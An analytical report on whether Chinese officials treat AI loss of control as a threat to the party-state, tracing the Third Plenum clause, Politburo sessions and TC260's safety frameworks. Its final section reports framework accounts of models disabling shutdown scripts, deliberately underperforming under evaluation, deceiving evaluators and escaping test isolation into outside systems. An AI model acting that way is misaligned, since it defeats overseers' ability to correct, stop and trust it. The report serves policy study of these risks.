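# How Chinese officials and experts treat loss of control over AI as a threat to China's own security

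## What loss of control means, and who speaks for China

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI), or *shikong* (失控) in Chinese, means that AI systems act outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener raised this worry in the early days of computing, and Chinese officials, regulators and scientists have begun to write about it in the past few years. Some who warn of the danger also argue to governments that a system nobody can control would first endanger the state that built it. China is an obvious place to try that argument because its companies build some of the world's strongest models and the Communist Party treats the safety of its own rule as the foundation of national security. Before American and Chinese officials met in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged them to discuss loss of control.

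### What the term covers

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with technical advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, including China, reserves the term "loss of control" for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. An AI system would need abilities that could defeat human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. A chatbot that gives an answer its makers did not want would not qualify. The report also sets aside the slower, "passive" case, in which people hand so many decisions to AI that their own control weakens. Experts disagree sharply about how likely loss of control is. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never become capable enough or that monitoring would catch a dangerous system in time.

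Other researchers set a lower threshold for loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale that runs from deviation to strict loss of control. Such a scale can include an incident that engineers notice and end the same day, which the stricter definition excludes.

Misuse by people is a different danger from loss of control. When a chatbot gives a terrorist weapons advice, the harm comes from the system doing what its user asks. Bengio and colleagues accordingly separate malicious use from loss of control, which they class as a malfunction, though they allow that someone could deliberately instruct a system to escape human control.

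An enemy's use of AI is also different from loss of control, since a foreign army that attacks with AI may have full control of its systems. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) based a theory of deterrence largely on fear of rivals. They argue that any state that bids aggressively for sole dominance in AI should expect other states to sabotage the attempt.

A chatbot that produces content the party dislikes, such as criticism of one-party rule, may alarm a Chinese regulator, but the developer can still control it by retraining it or switching it off.

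### The self-threat argument

Elon Musk put an early version of the argument to Chinese leaders in person. After a visit in May 2023, he said he had warned them that a digital superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, could usurp the party's power (Butts, *Elon Musk says China is 'on team humanity'*). Tangermann quoted him as saying that "No government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence" and that he thought the warning "did resonate", though this is Musk's own account of how his hosts reacted. The physicist and AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark made a similar argument in a report carried by Newsio's *China's AI balancing act* (2024). He said Beijing would have an incentive not to build such a system even if the United States did not exist, because it wants to stay in control.

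Laid out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. Developers may build AI systems that can plan, act and resist correction better than the people in charge of them.
2. Nobody has a reliable method of keeping such systems under control.
3. A system that slips control does so first inside the networks, companies and ministries of the country that runs it, so that country's government loses power before its rivals do.
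4. A government that wants to keep its power therefore has a reason to restrain its own developers, whatever its rivals do.

The first two steps are technical, and they are as true or false in Washington as in Beijing. The claim about who suffers first is weaker. A runaway system with an internet connection could spread beyond the country that built it, and if it harmed every country at once, the builder would be in no special danger. The conclusion also has to account for competition between countries, because a government can accept the whole self-threat argument and still decide that coming second is worse. The South China Morning Post's *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* described this dilemma some years ago: with other powers pursuing superintelligence, Beijing must compete to win even if it risks unleashing something it cannot control.

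The first question is whether anyone with power in Beijing has accepted the argument that runaway AI threatens the Chinese state. The second is whether concern for party rule makes them more likely to accept it, as some of the argument's advocates expect. An official who says that runaway AI threatens humanity has conceded a good deal, but has not yet said that it threatens the Chinese state.

### Three Chinese words

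American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue between Brookings, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) found early on that a lack of shared definitions limited how precisely they could understand each other, a speaker recalled at an event transcribed by Brookings (2025). They began a glossary, and for a round in Munich in February 2025 the two sides proposed 20 terms about AI risk and exchanged definitions of nine, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The work is unfinished, and in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren still put shared definitions first among the tasks of a standing channel between the governments.

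*Anquan* (安全) is the most troublesome term because it means both "safety" and "security". Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), borrows a distinction between the English words in which safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm its surroundings may do to the system. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, English readers could see a change of mission that is lost in Chinese, where both words are *anquan*. Zhao, who teaches cyber security at Wuhan University, thinks using one word for both causes practical problems. Suppose a carmaker argues that its self-driving system handles every hazard the company has identified, and an attacker then slips in a software update that alters what the car perceives. Reviewers who see only an "*anquan* problem" may ask whether the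 list of hazards was complete and never ask for an analysis of possible attackers. Zhao would keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* (安保) for security.

By Zhao's distinction, loss of control starts as a safety problem because the harm comes from the system. But a Chinese official who calls for "AI *anquan*" may be thinking of hackers or subversive text. English versions of one national standard translate the word differently. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) sets basic *anquan* requirements for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. The Chinese drafters used "security requirements" in their English title. Georgetown University's translators chose "safety" because they judged that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems. However, the first content risk the standard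 lists is incitement to subvert state power, which is a deliberate act.

*Kekong* (可控), "controllable", doesn't specify who is in control. It can refer to human control of a machine, political control, cybersecurity or domestic ownership of a technology. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses two of these senses on a single page. The article appeared in a series on AI that is *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), a stock phrase for technology that China can make and run without foreign suppliers. In the abstract, Liu and colleagues warn that a future machine's *zizhu* consciousness may be uncontrollable. *Zizhu* means "autonomous" both times, but the series title refers to the country's autonomy and the abstract to the machine's.

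The common formula *anquan, kekao, kekong* (安全、可靠、可控) is ambiguous in the same way. It can be translated as "safe, reliable and controllable", which suggests that engineers can shut the system off. "Secure, dependable and under our own control" is just as defensible, and would suit a rule on buying Chinese chips. Context sometimes settles the meaning. In a passage of the regulator's AI Safety Governance Framework, the formula comes just before a demand that AI always remain under human control, so the first reading is correct there. Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 is less clear. As quoted in CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a state research institute's report on AI risk governance, it calls for AI with more *anquan*, reliability, controllability and fairness, without indicating which meaning is intended.

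*Shikong* is no more precise. Li Qiang, a scholar of military law who shares a name with China's premier, wrote the entry on it in CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). He found "no established definition" in Chinese writing on AI, where the term is treated simply as the opposite of control. Li proposes that control is lost when either a system fails to operate in line with the goals people intended or people cannot effectively oversee and intervene in what it does. The second condition is close to Bengio and colleagues' definition, but the first is broad enough to include a chatbot that misunderstands a request.

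Li then lists, as a type of *shikong*, "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Drawing on the regulator's framework, he describes extremists using a model to learn how to make weapons. In English this is called misuse, because the state loses control of dangerous knowledge while the model still follows its user's instructions. Li's suggested legal analogies also concern state control. He borrows two tests from international law for whether a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" covers organising and planning the group's operations, while "effective control" requires direct orders for particular acts.

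The gap is not unique to Chinese texts. Mueller and Snell (2026), who define control in terms of setting and achieving goals, complain that even authors who discuss loss of control at length do not first establish what control is. Still, a Chinese text that contains the word *shikong* may not be about runaway AI, so the sentence around the word needs reading before anyone counts it as evidence.

### Political security at the base

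Xi set out what he called a holistic approach to national security in April 2014, at the first meeting of the party's new national security commission. The government's May 2025 white paper, *China's National Security in the New Era* (bilingual edition, Foreign Languages Press, 2025), lists 20 fields that the approach covers, from the military and food to the deep sea, data and artificial intelligence. Some fields rank above others. National security takes the people's safety as its purpose and is "grounded in political security". The Chinese word translated here as "grounded" is *genben* (根本), which China Daily (2025) translates as "the fundamental task" and the Jamestown Foundation's *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History* as "root".

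Political security, or regime security, means the safety of party rule, the socialist system and official ideology. The white paper says the vital thing is to preserve the party's governing status. *Security*, an entry in the Decoding China dictionary of Chinese political terms, concludes that state security should ultimately be understood as security for the party. Officials must consider political security when planning security in every other field, and must stop non-political risks from turning into political ones.

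In principle, the doctrine can accommodate the self-threat argument. It lists AI among its fields, and a system that escaped control and disrupted government would be a clear case of a technical risk becoming political. At a 2023 meeting of the security commission under Xi, officials called in the same sentence for efforts to safeguard political security and to improve the governance of internet data and AI, according to PBS's *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures*. But the threats to political security named in the white paper are Western infiltration, "color revolutions" and separatism, which are all the work of people. The white paper mentions AI elsewhere as a source of "unpredictable risks" to every country, and does not explicitly link a machine acting on its own to the fall of the party.

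### Whose words count

Chinese texts on AI risk range from decisions of the party's Central Committee to remarks by professors, and foreign readers often quote them as if they weighed the same. In descending order of authority:

| Source | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Central Committee decision | The leadership has put a subject on the agenda, and ministries must respond | How worried anyone is; the subject may get one clause |
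| Official summary of a Politburo study session, a lecture and discussion for the party's top 24 or so officials | What the leaders chose to hear about and want officials to repeat | What anyone argued in the room |
| Speech by the top leader | The wording that officials below will copy | Private belief, above all when foreigners are in the audience |
| Minister's essay | How one ministry reads the leader's line, and what work it wants for itself | A position of the whole government |
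| Regulator's framework | Which risks officials have classified, and what they advise | Whether companies comply |
| Think-tank report | Which ideas circulate near policymakers | Whether policymakers agree |
| Scientist's statement | What a prominent expert will say in public | The view of the state |

The Third Plenum decision of July 2024, which called for an AI safety oversight system, belongs in the top row. Sources in the lower rows tend to be more candid. A scholar can explain his fears at length, whereas a Central Committee text is revised by many people and gives no reasons.

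The lower rows deserve more attention than their rank suggests. In *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Arcesati and Creemers examined several translated documents. Creemers found that experts close to the state commonly study a technology, diagnose its risks and prescribe a policy, which gives outsiders some idea of the rules to come. Experts occasionally influence the rules directly, and *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes one such case. In April 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main AI regulator, published draft rules for generative AI that required developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all training data and outputs, which was effectively impossible. Scholars held roundtables and published specific amendments, companies lobbied quietly, and the final version in July adopted many of the experts' suggestions.

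*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* collects statements that are mostly in Chinese and on Chinese platforms. Many come from speeches to Chinese audiences that were not publicized abroad. This makes them better evidence that the scientists' warnings are sincere and not a show for foreigners, though they are not evidence of what the Politburo thinks.

### Three tests

Statements from people of any rank may not lead to action, so it helps to ask whether a risk appears in official texts, whether regulators write it into rules, and whether it changes what developers build.

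Forbidden content passes all three tests, and the rules on it show how the Chinese system treats a real concern. The 2025 standard names 31 risks in training data and generated content, none of which concerns a system that escapes control. It directs providers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refresh it monthly and make sure that at least 90 percent of a model's sampled output is free of those risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek gave stock praise of government policy and named no programmes, while Alibaba's named some, with official messaging mixed in. One question to three models is a small trial, but the answers fit the rules closely.

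In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed an AI safety pledge that some Western analysts took as a sign of shared concern about catastrophic risks. But ten of the 17 also contributed to the content standards, and China Media Project concludes that the companies' idea of *anquan* is probably the party's, which puts political security first. The overlap is a good reason not to read too much into a pledge, though a company can worry about both forbidden answers and runaway systems.

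Each test can mislead. Officials may name a risk to please foreign guests, or leave it out of the rules because they think it is ten years away. Even a change in what companies build proves little until other causes are ruled out, because a developer that holds back a powerful model may be afraid of it or may be short of chips.

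## The 2024 Third Plenum decision and what followed from it

In July 2024 the party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety. The instruction is a single clause, 建立人工智能安全监管制度, which the party's official English version translates as "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) translates it more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". *Jianguan* (监管), the word for oversight, covers both watching an industry and making rules for it, so the clause does not specify whether the party wanted monitoring, licences or a law.

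The clause comes from the decision of the Third Plenum, a meeting held about every five years at which party leaders set economic and social policy.

### Where the clause stands

The decision has 60 numbered items. Item 51, on "public security governance", is in the part on national security. It covers emergency response, disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drug safety and biological risks before turning to AI. The AI clause is in the same sentence as cybersecurity.

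Sheehan infers from the surrounding items that the leaders had in mind large-scale threats to the public, comparable to natural disasters, industrial accidents or epidemics. He is also confident that they did not mean forbidden content, because the decision has a separate provision on generative AI in a passage on cyberspace and public opinion. China Media Project treats the two provisions as one and presents the oversight system as a way of managing generative AI. Their placement is evidence against that reading, since the generative AI provision is in the part on culture and the oversight provision comes eleven items later, just after biosecurity. The party was also already enforcing its content rules in detail, so a clause about some other danger would add something new.

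Bit Wise's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* supports a more sceptical view. The decision contains 300 reform measures, which the party wants in place by 2029, and mentions AI four times: in the safety clause, the generative AI provision, a list of strategic industries and a list of topics for international cooperation. Bit Wise concludes that AI was not a central focus, but also quotes Sheehan's first reaction on social media: "Big deal, imho." By late August Sheehan was calling the safety clause "brief, but potentially consequential".

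Xi's presentation of the decision suggests that the clause had some importance. He headed the drafting group, which considered 1,911 suggested amendments and made 221 changes. When he explained the draft to the plenum, he summarized the national security measures in a single paragraph. He named only a few of them, including AI oversight but not food safety, biosecurity or cybersecurity, and did not explain the choice.

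### What leaders had said before

At a May 2023 meeting of the National Security Commission that discussed AI together with political security, participants called on officials to prepare for "worst-case and extreme scenarios", according to PBS. That warning was about national security as a whole. On AI, a state newspaper reported a call to assess potential risks and ensure that it was safe, reliable and controllable.

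Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou note in DigiChina's *Forum* that leaders had used the same wording at a Politburo study session in 2018. Sheehan thinks that in those years it mostly expressed a wish for national control over the technology. Its return in 2023 is therefore weak evidence that anyone feared AI would escape human control.

The idea of human control entered official language separately. In September 2021 an expert committee under the science ministry published six ethical norms for AI, one of which included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The norms were soft law from one ministry, but Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 used almost the same words, which gave them the top leadership's endorsement. A few weeks later, at a summit in Britain, China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI, though Sheehan notes that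 Beijing also had a diplomatic motive for signing, as it did not want others to write international rules without it.

Premier Li Qiang went further at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, where he described human control over AI as a red line, according to *AI Safety in China* (2025) by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. Xi's drafting group had begun work in December 2023. Its members therefore had recent wording from both Li and Xi for the danger of losing control, but they left it out of the decision. They may only have been saving space, since the decision gives most measures a clause or two and no explanation.

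### How the party explained the clause

Party members could read the reasoning behind the decision in study guides. Two publishing houses under the party's propaganda and organisation departments produced one of these guides, and the Washington think tank CSIS has translated part of it. In a talk titled *AI Policy in China*, Ng (2024) of Concordia AI said that Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee co-edited the official study materials. That would give the materials unusual authority, although CSIS credits this guide to teams at the publishers.

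CSIS's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution* gives three reasons, under Question 97, why China needs the oversight system: AI is developing fast, good economic development depends on safety, and China wants to lead in global AI governance.

In the passage on development, the compilers write that humanity has learned hard lessons from developing first and governing later, and that China should abandon "extensive growth at the expense of safety". In Chinese economic writing, "extensive" (粗放) growth means adding more inputs with little regard for quality. The compilers say officials should develop and govern at the same time, and examine each disruptive innovation for "loopholes or blind spots". This advice competes with an older party saying that policy advisers often quote to argue the opposite: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

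The guide says less about what might go wrong. It lists changes in employment, strains on law and social ethics, invasions of privacy and challenges to the norms of international relations, and says these could deeply affect "government management, economic security, social stability" and global governance. This is the closest the guide comes to arguing that loss of control over AI threatens China's own security, because it treats AI as something that could make the country harder to govern. But AI could cause all of these problems while doing exactly what its users asked. The guide also mentions "unpredictable security risks", which could include loss of control, but does not specify them.

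Two other answers in the guide help show that AI was far from the centre of security thinking. Question 95 lists 16 fields of national security, from politics and the military to the polar regions. AI is not among them, although question 97 describes AI security as an important part of the same doctrine. Question 99, on threats to the party's ruling position, blames "hostile forces" engaged in infiltration, sabotage, subversion and separatism, and does not list AI as a threat.

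An opinion article in the party newspaper, the *People's Daily*, addressed the technical problem more directly. Its author stressed the risks of large models, the kind of system behind modern chatbots, and called for research into "frontier safety technology" and the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models", in Sheehan's translation. Sheehan found the official commentary mixed overall. It pointed towards large-scale dangers but did not make clear which ones.

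Some readers found an economic purpose in the clause. In *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*, Zhang and Li (2025), economists at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, call the oversight system both an inevitable response to AI's risks and a first step that would remove institutional obstacles and release new growth. This view, in which a regulator helps the industry expand, differs from the idea that the state must restrain its AI developers to survive.

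### From Davos to the emergency plan

Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier and one of the party's top seven leaders, took up a similar theme at Davos on 21 January 2025. He compared AI to a car on a highway, saying that the driver cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. He also described disorderly competition in AI as a "gray rhino", a Chinese policy term for a danger that people neglect even though it is highly likely. He said China "will not engage in reckless international competition".

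Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) treats the remark as a sign of growing concern, because top officials rarely use the label and its earlier uses in finance coincided with government action. But Ding applied the label to competition between countries. He was speaking to a foreign audience while Beijing was objecting to American export controls on chips, and a warning against rivalry suited that complaint. His comparison with brakes also supports speed as much as caution, since a driver who trusts the brakes can go faster. Ding implied that AI without safeguards would be dangerous for China too, but he did not suggest that China should build less AI.

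The clause had more visible effects on domestic planning. On 25 February 2025 the government released a revised National Emergency Response Plan, the first since 2005. The plan lists AI safety among the risks that officials must monitor, along with animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. Three days later the Politburo held a study session on public security. The official account also grouped AI with disaster prevention, workplace safety, food and drugs, and cybersecurity, and called for action before accidents happen. By then a think tank with ties to the security authorities was predicting, based on the plenum, that AI safety would be a key area of work for the next five years.

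The emergency plan is the best evidence that officials had begun to think of AI as a possible source of disasters. It also narrows down the kind of disaster they had in mind, because emergency planners expect to detect an event, respond to it and recover. That approach suits an AI failure that disrupts a power grid or payment system for a few days, and it might suit a system that escapes its controls and is caught. It is much less useful against loss of control in the strict sense, where recovery may be impossible.

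Economic officials moved more slowly. The premier's annual work report in March 2025 did not address AI safety. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning body, mentioned AI safety in its own report for the first time, with a phrase about "integrating safety and ethics" into AI research and use.

### The study session of April 2025

The Politburo held a study session on AI on 25 April 2025, its first on the subject since 2018. It holds these single-subject sessions roughly every six weeks, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. In the official Chinese summary, the topic was strengthening the development and *jianguan* of AI, the same word for oversight that the plenum had used.

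Xi told the meeting that AI brings both "unprecedented development opportunities" and "unprecedented risks and challenges". He asked for faster work on laws, policies, application rules and ethical guidelines, and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025) says this was the first time the Chinese government had called AI's risks unprecedented, and one of the most specific accounts of safety mechanisms in any high-level text. Wagner and Zhou add that leaders usually give AI safety a sentence or two, but this time it got a paragraph. They trace the idea of monitoring and emergency response to the 2021 ethics norms and the February emergency plan.

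Most of the summary is about Xi's other goals: breakthroughs in advanced chips and basic software, more use of AI in industry, and a lead over competitors. He asked for hardware and software that did not depend on foreign suppliers (*zizhu kekong*), and later for AI that is safe, reliable and *kekong* ("controllable"). He did not say whether the second *kekong* meant control over a machine's behaviour.

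The specialists in DigiChina's collection disagreed about how much had changed. Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called the remark on risks Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to date and expected regulation to follow soon. Helen Toner, of CSET, was struck by how little the message had changed since 2018. The summary does not mention generative AI, large language models, agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) or artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's). The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, is an expert in computer vision and pattern recognition who has rarely discussed large models in public.

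Singer is right that the wording was stronger and came from Xi, whose words carry the most weight. But Toner's observation matters more for loss of control, because everything in Xi's paragraph on risk could refer only to deepfakes, unemployment and hackers. Wagner and Zhou consider it plausible that the Politburo discussed more extreme dangers, but acknowledge that outsiders can't confirm it.

Johanna Costigan, of the Paulson Institute, another American think tank, disputes the assumption that the party would never permit a superhuman intelligence it might not control. Costigan sees Chinese policymakers as tacitly supportive of AGI, provided that it is economically useful and has basic safety mechanisms. Paul Triolo, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, thinks the leaders' idea of an existential threat is probably falling behind the United States. Both were interpreting a short official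 summary without access to the meeting itself, but the summary supports their readings better than it supports the view that the Politburo feared a machine taking power.

### Into law and the Five-Year Plan

In the months after the session, Chinese authorities issued more instructions to use AI than to restrain it. In August 2025 the State Council issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, which promotes faster adoption in almost every industry and part of society until 2035. On 28 October, about fifteen months after the plenum, the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law for the first time. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, a new Article 20 commits the state to support AI research, supply data and computing power, improve ethics guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring, evaluation and safety oversight. The amendment put AI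 safety oversight into national law as a general commitment.

The Central Committee's proposal for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, repeats much of Xi's list from April, calling for laws, policy systems, application norms and ethical guidelines. In the translation given in Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*, this call comes shortly after an ambition to "seize the commanding heights of AI industrial applications".

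The legislature published the finished plan in March 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) counts 30 mentions of AI in it. The plan calls for managing risk over the whole life of an AI system, with "safety monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response", which is nearly the phrase Xi used the year before. It also calls for stronger algorithm registration and security assessments. Five-year plans shape budgets and officials' incentives for years, so repeating the phrase in one helps agencies that want staff or money for this work.

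The only concrete AI risks in the plan are "data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches". The plan addresses employment more often, with provisions on monitoring the labour market, retraining and help for people who lose their jobs. It also calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development", which is cautious but favourable wording. Concordia AI reports no condition attached to this goal, though this would have been a natural place for one if the leaders had come to see highly capable AI as a threat to the state.

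The planning commission's report for 2026 was firmer than the previous one, proposing to speed up "the construction of an AI safety risk prevention and control framework" and to advance AI legislation. The legislature promised only to strengthen its research on the subject, as it had in 2025. Concordia AI saw no sign that a general AI law was close.

People with less authority spoke more freely at the same annual meetings. The industry minister said that AI must remain under people's control. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, proposed an AI emergency system that would involve several ministries and include regular drills. Qi Xiangdong, a delegate to the state's political advisory body, warned that AI with "superhuman" abilities and wide permissions could escape human control and make cyberattacks much easier. Qi chairs a cybersecurity company and recommended more use of AI in cyber defence,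 so he had a commercial interest in raising the alarm, but he described a danger that the plan had left out.

### A state emergency or an item on a list

Ng and Sheehan both attach importance to what the clause is grouped with. Ng called it one of the strongest public signals that people at the top of the Chinese system worry about AI safety. Later texts support this reading in one respect. Officials kept AI safety among public emergencies in February 2025 and described it in the language of emergencies in April 2025 and March 2026, rather than moving it back under internet content or industrial policy. This consistency suggests that at least some officials cared about the clause.

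The case for reading the plenum clause as a generic item rests on what the same texts leave out. The clause names no risk or responsible agency, and it sets no deadline beyond the 2029 target for all the reforms. The examples in the study guide and the Five-Year Plan are jobs, privacy and deepfakes, which are familiar worries in any country. Party documents also routinely copy one another. Five appearances of a phrase may reflect one decision by Xi's drafters and four cases of officials repeating it out of obedience, so the repetition is weaker evidence of conviction than it seems.

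The first reading is more accurate about how the party classified AI, and the second about what the party said AI might do. By early 2026, officials had accepted that AI could cause an emergency in China, whether or not an enemy was involved. The argument that loss of control over AI threatens China's own security depends on that premise. But officials had not said that an AI acting on its own could cause such an emergency, or that the party could lose power as a result.

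The clause does not mention the risk of AI itself escaping human control. Neither do the study guide's answer on the clause, the summary of the April session or the list of risks in the Five-Year Plan. The leadership's clearest references to human control, in Xi's initiative of October 2023 and Li's remarks at Davos, were for an international audience. Instructions to Chinese officials used the older and vaguer formula, "safe, reliable and controllable". But less than two months after the plenum, the regulator's standards committee published a document in which AI competes with people for control, and Xi spoke of "loss of control" in Shanghai in July 2026.

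## The regulator's AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

Regulators described the danger that party leaders had left out of their instructions. In September 2024 TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, issued an AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists AI risks and advises on handling them. The framework says a future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with people for control. TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and has issued a new version each September since, during the country's annual cybersecurity week.

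Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that government technical bodies, research labs, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the 2025 version of the framework. They conclude that TC260 was writing mainly for a domestic audience, even though it publishes an official English translation and presented the first version as a way to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. TC260 released the 2025 version at a domestic event, a week before a United Nations meeting where China promoted something else, and the first version had quickly led to Chinese technical standards. If they are right, the passages on loss of control are harder to dismiss as diplomacy than Xi's initiative or Li Qiang's remarks at Davos.

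### From a future machine to reported incidents

According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the 2024 version of the framework covered flaws in the technology, dangers in its use and indirect effects on society. The indirect effects included a future self-aware AI beyond human control, along with job losses, data centres' electricity use and students losing their creativity by relying on AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* nevertheless credited TC260 with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks", meaning dangers from the most capable models.

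Version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, adds a sudden leap in intelligence to the same scenario. Such a leap would leave officials little time to notice anything, which is a problem for a government that intends to monitor AI and give early warning. The new version also adds a fifth governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控). The framework already listed loss of control as a risk, and the principle makes preventing it a stated aim. A new appendix on trustworthy AI starts with human control and calls for people to keep "the final decision-making authority" at critical stages.

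TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026. In the preface, the drafters write that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" tendency, as models optimize themselves and improve recursively, and that people should be alert to whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, is one way the leap described in version 2.0 could happen, and the drafters now treat it as a visible trend.

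The AI Safety Governance Framework also lists runaway behaviour among the ordinary defects of models, alongside "hallucination", the tendency to make things up. It says that to complete a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorization, and get around safeguards. The model may even deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

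A box beside this entry gives three kinds of incident, which TC260 attributes to industry reports without naming a model or company:

- After a user ordered a shutdown, some models rewrote or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with the task.
- Some models that discovered they were under evaluation deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
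- To raise their test scores, some models exploited flaws in the test environment, broke out of isolation and intruded into real outside systems.

The drafters conclude that such behaviour could defeat safety constraints and let models evade human intervention. They also say it casts doubt on safety evaluations, since a model that hides its abilities can pass a test it should fail.

None of this requires a self-aware machine. A model may disable a shutdown script simply because the script would stop it from finishing its task. Incidents like these are not loss of control in the strict sense, but they would fit lower on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose. Still, an official would find it harder to dismiss a program that broke into someone's computer last year than the prospect of a conscious AI seeking power.

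In a separate entry on cyberattacks, TC260 warns that an agent pursuing a legitimate task may independently form the intention to attack, carry out the attack and, in severe cases, cause large-scale incidents without warning. The drafters report that advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks, escaped test environments and connected to outside networks. This is near the third step of the self-threat argument, because the harm spreads through computer networks without an enemy ordering it. However, the drafters do not claim that the country running the agent would suffer first.

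Version 3.0 keeps much of the older structure, including the appendix on trustworthy AI. The overview of risks still mentions escape from human control at the end, as something that might "even" happen among AI's wider effects on society. The fifth principle has the same title and still ends with the demand that AI always stay under human control, but it now opens with agents whose behaviour gets out of control.

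The remedies under that principle are laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xi asked for much the same things at the Politburo study session of April 2025, but his requests could then have been about deepfakes or hackers. TC260 has now put these remedies under a heading about loss of control. This shows that officials below Xi feel able to read his instructions as covering loss of control, though it doesn't prove that he meant them that way.

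The wording still needs careful reading, because the same principle also covers abuse and malicious use by people. In a passage on robots, the drafters use *shikong* for a single machine that goes wrong in a warehouse or a drone swarm and sets off a chain of accidents. An engineer could deal with that kind of malfunction by cutting the power.

### One risk among many

Loss of control is one of nearly thirty risks that Sheehan and Singer count in version 2.0 of the framework. The drafters also wrote more that year about several others, including the effect of AI on jobs, the misuse of models that anyone can download, and access to knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The longer treatment of loss of control was therefore part of a general expansion, and doesn't by itself show that the drafters had come to see it as more important than the other risks.

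Concern about politically sensitive content has had the most influence on binding rules. Sheehan and Singer describe it as the core driver of China's AI regulation so far, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns, and they do not expect that to change. They see the passages on weapons and loss of control as an attempt to think ahead about large-scale dangers.

Some of the countermeasures in version 2.0 are much more practical than others. To keep weapons knowledge from terrorists, it asks developers to exclude sensitive material from training data, which an inspector could at least try to check. For models that anyone can download, it asks only for better assessment of how their flaws spread. For loss of control, it proposes "circuit breakers and one-click control", meaning an emergency stop, in extreme situations.

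An emergency stop works only if the system cannot interfere with it, and the first incident in the 2026 box involves models that interfered with one. Version 3.0 identifies a second difficulty in its entry on unreliable safeguards. Users of an open-source model may remove or bypass its safety mechanisms, and its developer cannot repair every copy. A switch on the developer's servers would not stop those copies either. This is a particular problem for China, whose companies have released many of their models for download.

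The contents pages of version 3.0 also give some idea of the priorities. In the Chinese text, the technical remedies for all of AI's wider effects on society, including escape from human control, take up about one page, while an appendix on managing the risks of agents takes up nine. Some of that appendix may also help prevent loss of control, since an agent with narrow permissions can do less damage when it misbehaves. But a company could follow such advice purely to protect its agents' passwords from theft.

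Officials presented version 3.0 to the public as a matter of good management. The official announcement, carried in 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), promises to keep AI "safe and controllable" but does not mention loss of control. Neither does 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report on the new version's main points. It quotes Wang Zhiwei, of a CAC technical centre that helped with the drafting, who says gaps remain in routine testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. Li Yangchun, from another of the drafting bodies, describes a system where companies assess themselves, outsiders verify the results and regulators make spot checks. In English, China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) put agents in the headline.

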